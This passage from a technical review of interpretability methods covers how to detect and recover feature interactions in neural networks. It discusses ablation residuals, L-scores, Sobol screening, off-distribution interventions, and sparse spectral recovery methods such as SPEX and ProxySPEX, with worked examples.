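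Interactions were much stronger in the steering experiment, which added directions to the activations instead of removing features already present. The researchers tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, spread over 16 layers, on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. Single effects left 0.6424 of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairwise effects reduced this to 0.3891.

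The steering results covered 14 subjects with 100 questions each. Adding pairwise effects improved the ranking in ten subjects and worsened it in four. In chemistry the residual fell from 0.92 to 0.57, but in law it rose from 0.77 to 0.93. The best pairwise fit can't be worse than the best fit with single effects alone, so the rise in law must come from estimating the model with too little data.

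### Higher-order structure and fitting error

A held-out residual combines the variance that no model of the chosen order can explain with the error from estimating the model's coefficients from a limited number of runs. Only the first is evidence of higher-order interactions. Ma and colleagues separate the two mathematically and warn against treating their pairwise residual as a precise estimate of the first.

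A standard approximation for least squares gives the size of the second part. With m coefficients and M fitting runs, the held-out residual should be about 1 + m/(M − m − 1) times the true one. With 256 runs, the factor is 1.07 for the 17 coefficients of the single-effects model and 2.16 for the 137 coefficients of the pairwise model. Ma and colleagues also repeated the pairwise fit with fewer runs, which makes it possible to check the approximation:

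| Fitting runs | Held-out residual after pairs | Expected factor | Implied true residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.07% | 7.2 | 0.42% |
| 192 | 1.52% | 3.5 | 0.43% |
| 224 | 1.10% | 2.6 | 0.43% |
| 256 | 0.92% | 2.2 | 0.42% |

The held-out figure falls by a factor of more than three, but the implied residual hardly changes. Interactions among three or more features therefore seem to account for about 0.4% of the variance in these settings, and more than half of the reported 0.92% is fitting error.

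The same correction changes the share of the interaction that should be credited to pairs. For comparing numbers in Gemma-3 4B, the median residual before correction was 2.1% after single effects and 1.5% after pairs, so pairs seem to recover less than a third of what single effects miss. The corrected residuals are about 2.0% and 0.7%, so pairs recover about two thirds.

Fitting error explains less than half of the pairwise model's residual in the steering experiment. The experiment used 512 combinations for fitting, so fitting error inflates the residual by a factor of 1.37, and the measured 0.3891 corresponds to a true value of about 0.28. This is the study's best evidence for substantial interactions beyond pairs, though some of the residual may come from individual questions that switch between right and wrong at particular combinations. The estimate is also imprecise, since a smaller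 experiment with 384 combinations of 16 directions put the residual after single effects at 0.78 instead of 0.64.

### Random orders and the L-score

Another way to sample is to add the features one at a time in a random order and record how much each one contributes. Shamail and McWhite use such orders to compute an L-score for every pair of features. For features A and B, each order gives one point, with A's contribution on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The points form two clouds, one for orders where A came before B and one for orders where B came before A.

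If A and B are redundant, only the first to arrive contributes. The A-first cloud then stretches along the horizontal axis and the B-first cloud along the vertical axis. If the two features work only together, only the second to arrive contributes, so the clouds swap directions. The score combines the shapes of the two clouds:

L = e₁e₂(h₁ − h₂)/2

Subscript 1 refers to the A-first cloud and subscript 2 to the B-first cloud. The elongation e is r/(1 + r), where r is the variance along the cloud's longest direction divided by the variance across it. The orientation h is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle of the longest direction, so h is +1 for a horizontal cloud and −1 for a vertical one. The score is near +1 for redundancy, near −1 for synergy and near 0 for independent features.

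For a product of three features, Shamail and McWhite found a score of about −0.7 for every pair. Suppose the prediction improves by 1 only once A, B and C are all present. If A comes before B, the order A, B, C gives the point (0, 0), while A, C, B and C, A, B both give (0, 1), so the points form a vertical line. If B comes before A, the points form a horizontal line for the same reason. The same is true of the other two pairs, so without noise every pair would score −1.

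Shamail and McWhite take this pattern across the pairs as a sign of a three-way interaction, but they didn't test it against three separate pairwise interactions. Suppose that A and B, A and C, and B and C each add 1 when both members are present. The A-first points are then (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2). Both these points and the B-first points spread most along a diagonal, so the L-score is 0, which would normally indicate independence. If each pair instead matters on a different third of the inputs, pooling the inputs gives every pair a score of about −0.47. Three negative scores of equal size could therefore come from one noisy triple or from three pairs active on different inputs.

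Aghilar and colleagues show that this difficulty isn't specific to the L-score. They studied a model that predicts three-way parity, with random values replacing absent features. Its loss falls only when all three features are present. They prove that the usual signed scores for pairs either are zero, which hides the interaction, or spread it over the three pairs as values of size 1/4.

Plotting the contributions of all three features together can distinguish a true triple from a pair. In a true triple, only the last feature added contributes, whereas the two members of a pair can contribute before the third feature is added. This takes no new model runs, but with 1,000 features there would be 166 million plots to check.

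The evidence for the L-score also comes only from synthetic data with a few features. Shamail and McWhite tested functions such as A·B and A³·B along with irrelevant features, and didn't apply the score to the internal features of a trained network. Using k random orders of n features takes about kn runs, while the exhaustive version uses all n! orders. Shamail and McWhite suggest k should typically grow in proportion to n, so the number of runs would grow with n².

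### Random halves compared with random orders

The best sampling scheme depends on the interaction. For a k-way AND with k > 2, random orders reveal a member's effect more often than random halves do. Every order adds features until all are present, so at some point it completes the AND and switches the output on. A given member is the last of the k to arrive, and so causes the switch, with probability 1/k. In a random half, adding that member switches the output on only if the other k − 1 are all present, which has probability 1/2^(k−1). For k = 10, these probabilities are 1 in 10 and 1 in 512.

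The advantage comes from varying how many features are present. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) shows that a generalised Shapley value averages the scores for random subsets over all keep probabilities p from 0 to 1. For the AND, the other k−1 members are all present with probability p^(k−1), which averages 1/k over that range. Most of this average comes from values of p near 1, which random halves never use.

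For a majority vote, random halves are more likely than random orders to catch a feature changing the output. With five features, a given feature changes the output in three eighths of random halves, but in only one fifth of random orders, because it has to arrive third. With 101 features, the chances are about 8% for random halves and 1% for random orders.

A researcher can also keep independent features but change the keep probability. The theorem for SAR gives the residuals for the four functions:

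| Function | Half kept: after singles | Half kept: after pairs | Three quarters kept: after singles | Three quarters kept: after pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way AND | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Three-way OR | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Three-way parity | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Majority of five | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Keeping more features makes an AND look more additive and backups look less additive. It also lets a pairwise fit detect the interaction in the majority vote, because positive and negative pairwise differences no longer occur equally often. Any report of a residual therefore needs to include the keep probability p, and measuring at two values of p can reveal interactions that a single value would miss.

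Runs from random orders can also estimate averages over random halves. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives weights for converting contributions from random orders into Banzhaf values, and notes that each order provides a contribution for every feature. But with 1,000 features, nearly all the weight goes to steps where about 500 are present, so an order that takes 1,001 runs provides only as much information as about 56 direct comparisons on random halves, which would take 112 runs.

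Random orders aren't suitable for splitting the variance by the number of interacting features, either. If a random order stops at a random point, any two features are both present a third of the time, compared with a quarter when each feature is included independently with probability one half. Their presence is therefore correlated. Ma and colleagues point out that the decomposition behind SAR fails under such correlations, because terms for different sets no longer account for separate parts of the variance.

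### Screening one feature at a time

Influence can show which features matter in at least one combination without listing the combinations. The simplest way to estimate it is to use the paired runs described earlier, with and without feature i on the same random background. *Junta correlation is testable* (2019) calls this the trivial algorithm.

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), Fel, Cadène and colleagues used the same idea to explain image classifiers. They divided each image into an 11 × 11 grid and computed two scores for every region. The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that the region explains alone. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the region. A gap between the two means the region's effect depends on other regions.

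When on/off features are kept with probability 1/2, each member of a three-way AND has a first-order index of 1/7 and a total index of 4/7. Each member of a majority of five has a first-order index of 9/64 and a total index of 24/64, and the gap between the two shows an interaction that the average pairwise difference misses.

The method needs N(d + 2) runs for d features and N samples. Fel and colleagues used 32 samples, which took 3,936 runs for the 121 regions. With 32 samples, 1,000 features would need 32,064 runs, while testing each pair once from the empty background would need about half a million. A search that needs more computation can then skip the features with low scores.

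However, a relevant feature can still get a low score. A member of a ten-way AND changes the output on only one background in 512, so 32 samples would usually miss that background. The screen also doesn't identify a high-scoring feature's partners, so if the features form several separate interactions, it returns all their members in one list.

The screen needs matched runs because influential features can be very hard to find from random examples alone, as with noisy parity. But *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* (2013) notes that the search is easy if each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. In that case, the random subsets collected for SAR would also reveal the influential features.

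Aghilar and colleagues score each feature by its most extreme effects instead of its average. They record how much the feature improves the prediction when added to the starting background, and count any additional improvement on another background as synergy. They tested all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit. One name-mover head scored −0.235 on the starting background, but 1.018 higher on its best background. Extremes can reveal effects that are too rare to change an average much, but they are more sensitive to noise and require testing a wide range of backgrounds.

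### Whether heavy ablation describes the intact model

All these methods depend on runs in which many features are missing, and the model may never be in such a state on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can produce unnatural activations. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, a patch that takes one coordinate from one natural point and the other coordinate from another can land √2·r from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also reports shifts away from natural activations in three common methods, including replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions.

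Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A test of synergy may then detect an interaction that exists only in the damaged model. The experiment with 144 heads may be an example. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone, so those heads pushed towards the wrong name only when the model had lost the circuit that normally does the task.

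The same amount of ablation can do more damage to some inputs than to others. Fel and colleagues' method worked well on images, where it dimmed regions by random amounts. On film reviews, it removed about half the words at a time, often including the words that decided the sentiment. Its explanations of the language model BERT were then less accurate than those from removing one word at a time. When it removed only about 5% of the words at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

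Ma and colleagues' protocol removes about eight of 16 features and leaves the rest of the activation in place, so it is milder than removing half of everything. They also tested two weaker versions in nine of their settings. When they kept three quarters of the 16 features, pairs still improved the ranking in all nine, so the benefit doesn't depend on removing half of them. When they removed each feature at half strength, the residual after single effects fell in eight of the nine.

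The original interactions could still be real despite the second result. In a smooth model, halving every removal roughly halves the single effects and quarters the pairwise interactions, so the pairs' share of the variance falls to about a quarter of its original value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance the rest moves, times the greatest curvature of the response in between. When they moved only one head's activation towards its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

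Keeping activations close to natural ones doesn't rule out a false pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could respond to interventions. They then checked whether distance from natural activations identified the interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model, because those interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

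Their own test looks at later layers instead. It reruns the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained an intervention that had to avoid the directions known to carry the answer, and about 30% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. These results suggest false pathways are uncommon in ordinary patching, but the experiments didn't remove large random sets of features.

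Applying the same check to runs that show synergy would help, but it can miss unnatural combinations of values that are each normal on their own. When Liu and Chen tested such combinations by keeping every neuron of a hidden pathway within its natural range, the check became unreliable in most settings. Random subsets of features are likely to create these combinations, since each feature is either at its usual value or absent, and both can be normal on their own.

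## Recovering a few large interactions from designed tests

Testing random subsets of features can show how much of a model's response comes from interactions, but finding which features interact usually requires scoring every candidate set. Sparse recovery avoids this when only a few Fourier coefficients are large. The researcher designs the ablation patterns so that the results directly identify the sets with large coefficients.

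### Regression needs a list of candidates

The usual alternative is LASSO, a form of regression that chooses the coefficients F(R) to minimise

Σ [f(S) − Σ F(R) χ_R(S)]² + λ Σ |F(R)|

The outer sum in the first term runs over the tested subsets S. The second term penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero, so LASSO can work with fewer runs than there are coefficients. But it needs a column of data for every set R that might matter, which is 79 million columns for sets of up to five among 100 features.

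LASSO can find a set of features only if that set has its own column in the design matrix. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) proves this for a pair of features that have no effect individually. No recovery algorithm can detect such a pair from measurements of single effects, however many there are.

A list is still the better choice for small problems. Kang and colleagues note that LASSO on Fourier terms is feasible when there are few features and the order is low, and that it typically fits better than indices built on Möbius coefficients. Pairs remain manageable even with 1,000 features. If the runs use random halves, each pair's coefficient is the average of f(S)χ_R(S), and computing all 499,500 averages from 43,000 runs takes about 21 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds. Sparse recovery is therefore most useful for larger sets.

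### How SPEX identifies a set without listing it

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) works in five steps. "Switching" a feature here means removing it if it is present and restoring it if it is absent.

1. Choose b random groups, each with about half of the features. Run the model on all 2^b combinations of switched groups. A feature in two switched groups switches twice and so stays as it was.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the results. This produces 2^b bins, and each bin is a sum of coefficients. Two sets share a bin if they overlap each group in the same way, both in an odd number of features or both in an even number.
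3. Repeat the runs with an extra set P switched throughout. The coefficient of R changes sign if R and P have an odd number of features in common.
4. Look for bins with a single large coefficient. The pattern of sign changes identifies R, and the size of the bin gives F(R).
5. Do all of this for several groupings. Subtract each coefficient from every bin that contains it, which may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, and repeat.

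Take four features and the response

f = 3·s_A·s_B·s_C + 2·s_A − s_C·s_D

where each s is +1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. The researcher doesn't know this formula and has to recover its three coefficients from runs.

The first grouping has one group, {C, D}. The intact model gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and removing C and D gives −3 + 2 − 1 = −2. Half the difference between these outputs is 3. This is the odd bin, the sum of the coefficients for sets that contain exactly one of C and D. Half the sum of the outputs is 1, which is the even bin. The calculation for the second grouping is the same, but with {B, C}. The table repeats both calculations with one extra feature switched at a time.

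| Extra switch | {C, D} odd bin | {C, D} even bin | {B, C} odd bin | {B, C} even bin | Last bin after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| A | −3 | −3 | −1 | −5 | −2 |
| B | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| C | −3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The first odd bin always has size 3 and changes sign for A, B and C, so the set {A, B, C} has coefficient 3. The second odd bin changes sign for C and D, so {C, D} has coefficient −1. Both even bins vary in size, so each contains more than one coefficient. Subtracting the known coefficient of {A, B, C} from the second even bin leaves the last column. It always has size 2 and changes sign only for A, so {A} has coefficient 2.

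Many of the runs coincide, so the whole procedure takes ten distinct runs. Testing every subset would take 16.

### Shorter patterns from an error-correcting code

Switching one extra feature at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 features. If every set contained a single feature, ten repetitions would be enough. We could number the features in binary and, in each repetition, switch all those with a 1 in a particular digit. The pattern of sign changes would then give the feature's number in binary. But this fails for pairs, because features 1 and 2 together produce the same pattern as feature 3.

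BCH codes, developed to correct errors in digital communication, solve this by giving every set of up to t features its own pattern, which takes roughly t times as many repetitions. Kang and colleagues used t = 5, which takes 40 repetitions for 100 features and 55 for 1,000.

The code also tolerates some errors. A real bin contains many small coefficients besides the large one, and they can make a sign look wrong. The basic decoder is guaranteed to succeed if

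number of features in the set + number of wrong signs ≤ t

With t = 5, SPEX can therefore recover a three-way interaction despite up to two wrong signs, but a five-way interaction only if every sign is correct. SPEX also uses a second decoder that tries other values for the least certain signs and sometimes succeeds when more signs are wrong. Before it accepts a set, SPEX checks that the set belongs in that bin and that its pattern closely matches the measured values. SPEX builds on a sparse transform from 2014, whose original version failed on every problem that Kang and colleagues tried.

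With C groupings and p extra switches, the cost is at most

C × 2^b × (p + 1) runs

For C = 3 and b = 8, this is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs for 100 features and 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 for 1,000. The first figure is higher than the figure of about 20,000 that Butler and colleagues quote for SPEX. Ten times as many features increase the number of runs by only 37%. The researcher can run all the tests in parallel, since no pattern depends on an earlier result.

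### Crowded bins and interactions above the limit

The number of large coefficients matters more than the number of features. If 100 large coefficients fall at random into 256 bins, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of three groupings. With 1,000 large coefficients, these chances fall to 2% and 6%, and the subtraction step soon runs out of isolated coefficients to subtract.

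Many moderate coefficients cause a different problem. Suppose 100 coefficients have size 1 and 10,000 have size 0.1, so that each group accounts for half the variance. An average bin then contains 39 of the smaller ones, which typically add up to about 0.6 in either direction, enough to reverse about 5% of the signs. When a large coefficient shares its bin only with small ones, the basic decoder for 100 features would identify it about 88% of the time if it belongs to a single feature, 59% if it belongs to a triple and 10% if it belongs to a set of five. A stronger code would help, but t = 8 would increase the number of runs to 49,920.

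The same crowding limits how small a coefficient SPEX can find. Each of the 256 bins contains on average 1/256 of the variance, so before any subtraction, a coefficient that explains less than about 0.4% of the variance is usually smaller than the rest of its bin. SPEX avoids the simple list of averages but misses weaker interactions. For pairs, the list does better, and with 43,000 random runs it could pick out one that explains only 0.06% of the variance.

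An interaction among six features exceeds the limit of t = 5 even when no signs are wrong, so the decoder usually finds no acceptable set. The interaction's coefficient then stays in its bins and interferes with the other coefficients there. Parity of 100 features is about as sparse as a function can be, but SPEX with t = 5 isn't designed to find it. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm doesn't limit the order of the interactions it can find.

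### Results on words and sentences

The features in the SPEX experiments were parts of the input, not components inside the network. Kang and colleagues used words in 160 film reviews, words in 100 passages from DROP (a test of counting and arithmetic over text), and sentences in 100 examples from HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles). A small classifier, DistilBERT, scored the reviews. For the other two datasets, the experiments measured how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was to generate its original answer from the masked text.

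They measured faithfulness, the share of the variance in f that an explanation predicts on 10,000 new random masks. The table gives selected results with b = 8. The single-effects column shows the better result from two standard methods, LIME and Banzhaf values. The next column shows the best result from any index that scores larger sets.

| Features | SPEX | Single effects | Best listed interactions | Coefficients SPEX kept |
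|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 209 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not run | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | not run | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not run | 73 |

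SPEX beat single-effect methods in every length group with more than a few features, but the methods that list interactions matched or beat it on some short inputs. Kang and colleagues considered those methods too slow for longer inputs and compared SPEX only with single-effect methods there. But a text of 127 words has 8,001 pairs, and SPEX used about 30,000 runs, so they could have fitted a pairwise model. The results for long texts therefore show that interactions matter, but not that SPEX finds them better than a well-implemented pairwise method would.

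Some of the baselines were also poor choices for this measure. Shapley values add up to the model's response to the full text, but the test used texts with about half the words missing. On the longest reviews, their faithfulness was −17.31, far worse than always predicting the average.

SPEX needs many runs before it is useful. Butler and colleagues tested smaller budgets and found that SPEX was competitive with LASSO on single effects only toward the upper end of that range. On three of their four datasets, the budgets were too small for SPEX to identify influential features better than LASSO. For an input of 100 sentences, their largest budget was about 5,300 runs, which allows only 32 bins per grouping at SPEX's usual settings. They designed ProxySPEX to need fewer runs by assuming hierarchy as well as sparsity.

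HotpotQA comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions overlapped with these sentences about 6 to 9 percentage points more than those of third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the labels only list the sentences and don't specify how they combine. An explanation that picked out the right sentences one at a time would also score well.

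A more direct test used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two instances of "trolley", which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" alone with synonyms had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This confirms that the words matter together, but it doesn't prove a four-way interaction, because replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have been enough.

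*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used SPEX to choose interactions for simpler models of tabular data, with only 100 to 500 queries. The Spectral Explainer algorithm in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) is a different method from SPEX. It finds large Fourier coefficients, discards features with little influence and then searches the remaining features exhaustively.

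### The earlier Möbius method and its problem with noise

Several of the same researchers had first tried to recover Möbius coefficients in *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024). Their method uses the fact that f(S) is the sum of the coefficients of all subsets of S. Removing a group of features therefore deletes every coefficient whose set includes any of them, and the response drops by the sum of the deleted coefficients. Using several groups sorts the coefficients into bins according to which groups their sets contain features from.

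Extra runs, each with a group of features removed, then identify the set in a bin. A coefficient disappears if its set includes any removed feature, whereas in SPEX coefficients change sign. Each run therefore shows whether the set contains any feature in the group, much as a pooled blood test shows whether anyone in the pool is infected. For K coefficients on sets of up to t features, the number of runs grows as K·t·log n.

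In a six-word version of the film review that kept only the four largest coefficients, two groupings of four bins could separate all four with seven distinct runs. Identifying the sets by removing one extra word at a time brought the total to 56 runs, compared with 64 to test every subset. The reduction in runs becomes much larger with more features. In simulations with 100 coefficients and 1,000 features, the method recovered the function exactly from a tiny fraction of the possible subsets.

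Noise shrinks in SPEX's bins and grows in Möbius bins, as it does in single coefficients. With b = 8 and independent errors, a SPEX bin has one sixteenth of the error in a single response, while a Möbius bin can have 16 times as much. The 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues proves that a modified version of the Möbius method tolerates noise, but the proof adds noise of a fixed size to the bins, after the step that amplifies noise in the model's responses. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover noise in the responses, and the method later failed when they were noisy.

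In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) returned to this approach because an AND of d features has one Möbius coefficient but 2^d Fourier coefficients. Their algorithm chooses each test based on earlier results and isolates one coefficient at a time. For s coefficients on sets of up to d features, the number of tests grows as s·d·log(n/d), which is close to the theoretical minimum. A second version needs about d times as many tests but far fewer rounds. They tried the method on networks of logic gates and metabolic reactions, and list noise as an open problem.

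The algorithm also assumes that coefficients never cancel within a bin, because it discards any bin whose sum is zero. Redundant features violate this assumption. An OR of A and B has Möbius coefficients of 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. If the algorithm tests A first, the coefficients of A and the pair cancel, so it discards both. It would then report that only B matters, which is the same mistake a single removal test makes when a feature has a backup.

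### How strong the evidence for sparsity is

These methods depend on a few coefficients being large, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. In a 2024 paper, they reported early support for sparsity from three small tasks. Each task had about 20 features, few enough to compute all of the roughly one million Möbius coefficients, and a few thousand of these reproduced nearly all of the variation.

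Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that Möbius coefficients are sparse under three conditions. Here ū(m) is the average response with m features present, minus the response with none:

- No interaction involves more than M features.
- ū(m) never falls as m increases.
- Masking doesn't reduce the response too sharply, so that ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

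The number of large interactions of each order then grows at most roughly as n^p, unless positive and negative interactions almost cancel. With p around 1 or 2, this is far below the number of possible sets.

Ren and colleagues tested these conditions on three language models with 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each as features. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of sentences, and p was typically between 0.9 and 1.5. They counted an interaction as large if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 interactions were large, well below the theoretical limits of 184 to 293.

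Ten words are too few to show how the number of large interactions grows with text length. If 3% of all sets stayed large as texts became longer, a text of 100 words would have more large interactions than any method could find. The proof rules this out only when its conditions hold, and the experiment hardly tested the first condition because it set M to 9, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words.

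The theorem also concerns Möbius coefficients, while SPEX requires sparse Fourier coefficients. Sparse Möbius coefficients guarantee sparse Fourier coefficients only when each interaction involves few features. Ren and colleagues list cases where Möbius coefficients aren't sparse, including noisy outputs, periodic functions, ORs of many features and tasks that depend on every input, such as parity.

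More recent studies cover more models but still use few features. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) examined twelve model-dataset combinations with 20 prompts each and found that a few interactions were much stronger than the rest. It counted OR interactions separately, which avoids splitting a large OR into many Möbius coefficients. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced the output on every masked version of a prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models during fine-tuning.

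The best evidence at larger scale comes from SPEX itself, because faithfulness on new masks fairly tests whether a short list of coefficients is enough. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, an average of 82 coefficients predicted 71% of the variance. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) also found sparse, mostly low-order Fourier coefficients in protein models, using a budget of 100,000 runs and a maximum order of five. Predictions were usually better when each response was the average of 64 generated samples rather than their maximum, perhaps because the maximum is noisier.

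But a sparse set of interactions explains much less of the response on harder language tasks. On DROP, SPEX left between a third and a half of the variance unexplained in every length group. The remainder could come from many small interactions, from sets of more than five words, or from large coefficients that the decoder missed, and faithfulness alone doesn't show which.

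## Building up from smaller interactions

Sparse recovery treats every set of features as equally likely to matter. A search needs far fewer runs if large interactions occur only where smaller ones already exist, a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. Under this assumption, a researcher can first measure the effect of each feature alone, then test only pairs whose members matter, and then add features only to the pairs that interact.

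Statisticians who design experiments have long made the same assumption, which they call effect heredity. *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing* (Hamada and Wu, 1992) applied it to screening experiments that estimate many single effects from few runs. In these designs each estimate is mixed with several interactions, which most statisticians saw as a defect. By assuming sparsity and heredity, Hamada and Wu could use the mixing to find interactions the usual analysis had missed.

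Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, distinguish two versions of the assumption. Strong hierarchy allows a pair to interact only if both members have single effects, while weak hierarchy requires only one member to have a single effect. The documentation for the statistics software JMP (2026) extends both versions to larger sets. For an interaction among A, B and C, the strong version requires all three single effects and all three pairs, while the weak version requires only one single effect and one pair that includes it, such as B and BC.

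Suppose 20 of 1,000 features have single effects and 30 pairs interact. The assumptions leave this many sets to test:

| Order | No assumption | Weak hierarchy | Strong hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 499,500 | 19,790 | 190 |
| Triples | about 166 million | at most 29,940 | at most 57 |

The strong version can miss large interactions. In the film review, the pair "never" and "fails" has the largest Fourier coefficient of any set, but "fails" has an average effect of zero. A strong search would drop "fails" after the first round and never test the pair. A weak search would test the pair because "never" has an average effect of its own.

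Whether hierarchy holds also depends on the variables' zero point. Bien and colleagues point out that an interaction without single effects usually gains them when the zero point changes. For Möbius coefficients, zero is the state where every feature is absent, and for Fourier coefficients, it is halfway between absent and present. A three-way AND therefore violates hierarchy in its Möbius coefficients but satisfies it in its Fourier coefficients, and three-way parity does the opposite.

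In statistics, the evidence for heredity comes mostly from physical systems, so neural networks have to be tested separately. *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* (Xiang Li, 2006) analysed 113 data sets from published experiments and found that most active pairwise interactions were synergistic. When experimenters set each factor to the level that raised the output on its own, the interactions usually raised it further.

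### Fitting trees to the model's outputs

ProxySPEX relies on hierarchy but doesn't test candidate sets one by one. It has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the features, each subset being equally likely, and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the model's output from the features kept.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough for film reviews and image captions.
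4. Estimate those coefficients again by regression on the original runs, if this improves predictions for held-out runs.

A decision tree splits the runs by one feature at a time, each time using the feature that best separates high outputs from low ones. Gradient boosting fits one small tree to the outputs and the next to the remaining errors, continues for hundreds or thousands of trees, and adds their predictions together.

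For the film review, a tree could split first on "never" and then, in both branches, on "fails". Each of its four predictions is the average score of the texts that match:

| | "fails" absent | "fails" present |
|---|---|---|
| "never" absent | 1 | −2 |
| "never" present | −1 | 2 |

The tree finds the pair even though "fails" has no average effect, because "fails" affects the score within each branch. The word lowers the score by 3 when "never" is absent and raises it by 3 when "never" is present.

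The Fourier coefficients can be calculated from the bottom of the tree upwards. At each split, for each set of features, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients becomes the coefficient for that set, and half their difference becomes the coefficient for that set with the split feature added. With "never" present, the lower split gives a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of 1.5 for "fails". With "never" absent, it gives −0.5 and −1.5. At the top split, the half-sums are zero and the half-differences are 0.5 for "never" and 1.5 for the pair. These match the coefficients calculated from all eight scores. The conversion is exact, so any error in ProxySPEX comes from the trees' imperfect fit to the model.

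Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because fitting the trees also takes time.

Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than LASSO with single effects. Neither this evaluation nor the one of SPEX on long texts included a method that fits all pairs.

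Because ProxySPEX needs only random subsets, it can also use runs that someone else has collected. Butler and colleagues used results from 300,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 pictures, to look for training pictures that jointly affected a prediction. Redundant pairs tended to be near-duplicates, while synergistic groups often contained pictures of different classes that helped define the boundary between them. They chose these examples with a heuristic, which misclassified one pair of redundant bird pictures as synergistic.

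### How often the smaller sets are present

Butler and colleagues introduced the Direct Subset Rate to measure hierarchy. For each of the k feature sets with the largest Fourier coefficients, they calculate the share of its features that can be removed individually to leave another of the k sets. The rate is the average of these shares.

In the list ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the empty set scores 1 by convention. The sets {1} and {2} also score 1 each, because removing their only feature leaves the empty set. Removing 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which isn't, so {1, 3} scores 1/2. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

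The rate stayed above 80% for film reviews and captioned images, whatever the length of the list. Taken alone, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because single features score 100% whenever the empty set is on the list. A list with the empty set, eight single features and one triple without any of its pairs would score 90%. But Butler and colleagues also found that they could build up nearly 100% of the sets one feature at a time, with every intermediate set on the list. A triple without any of its pairs would fail that test, so there can have been few of them.

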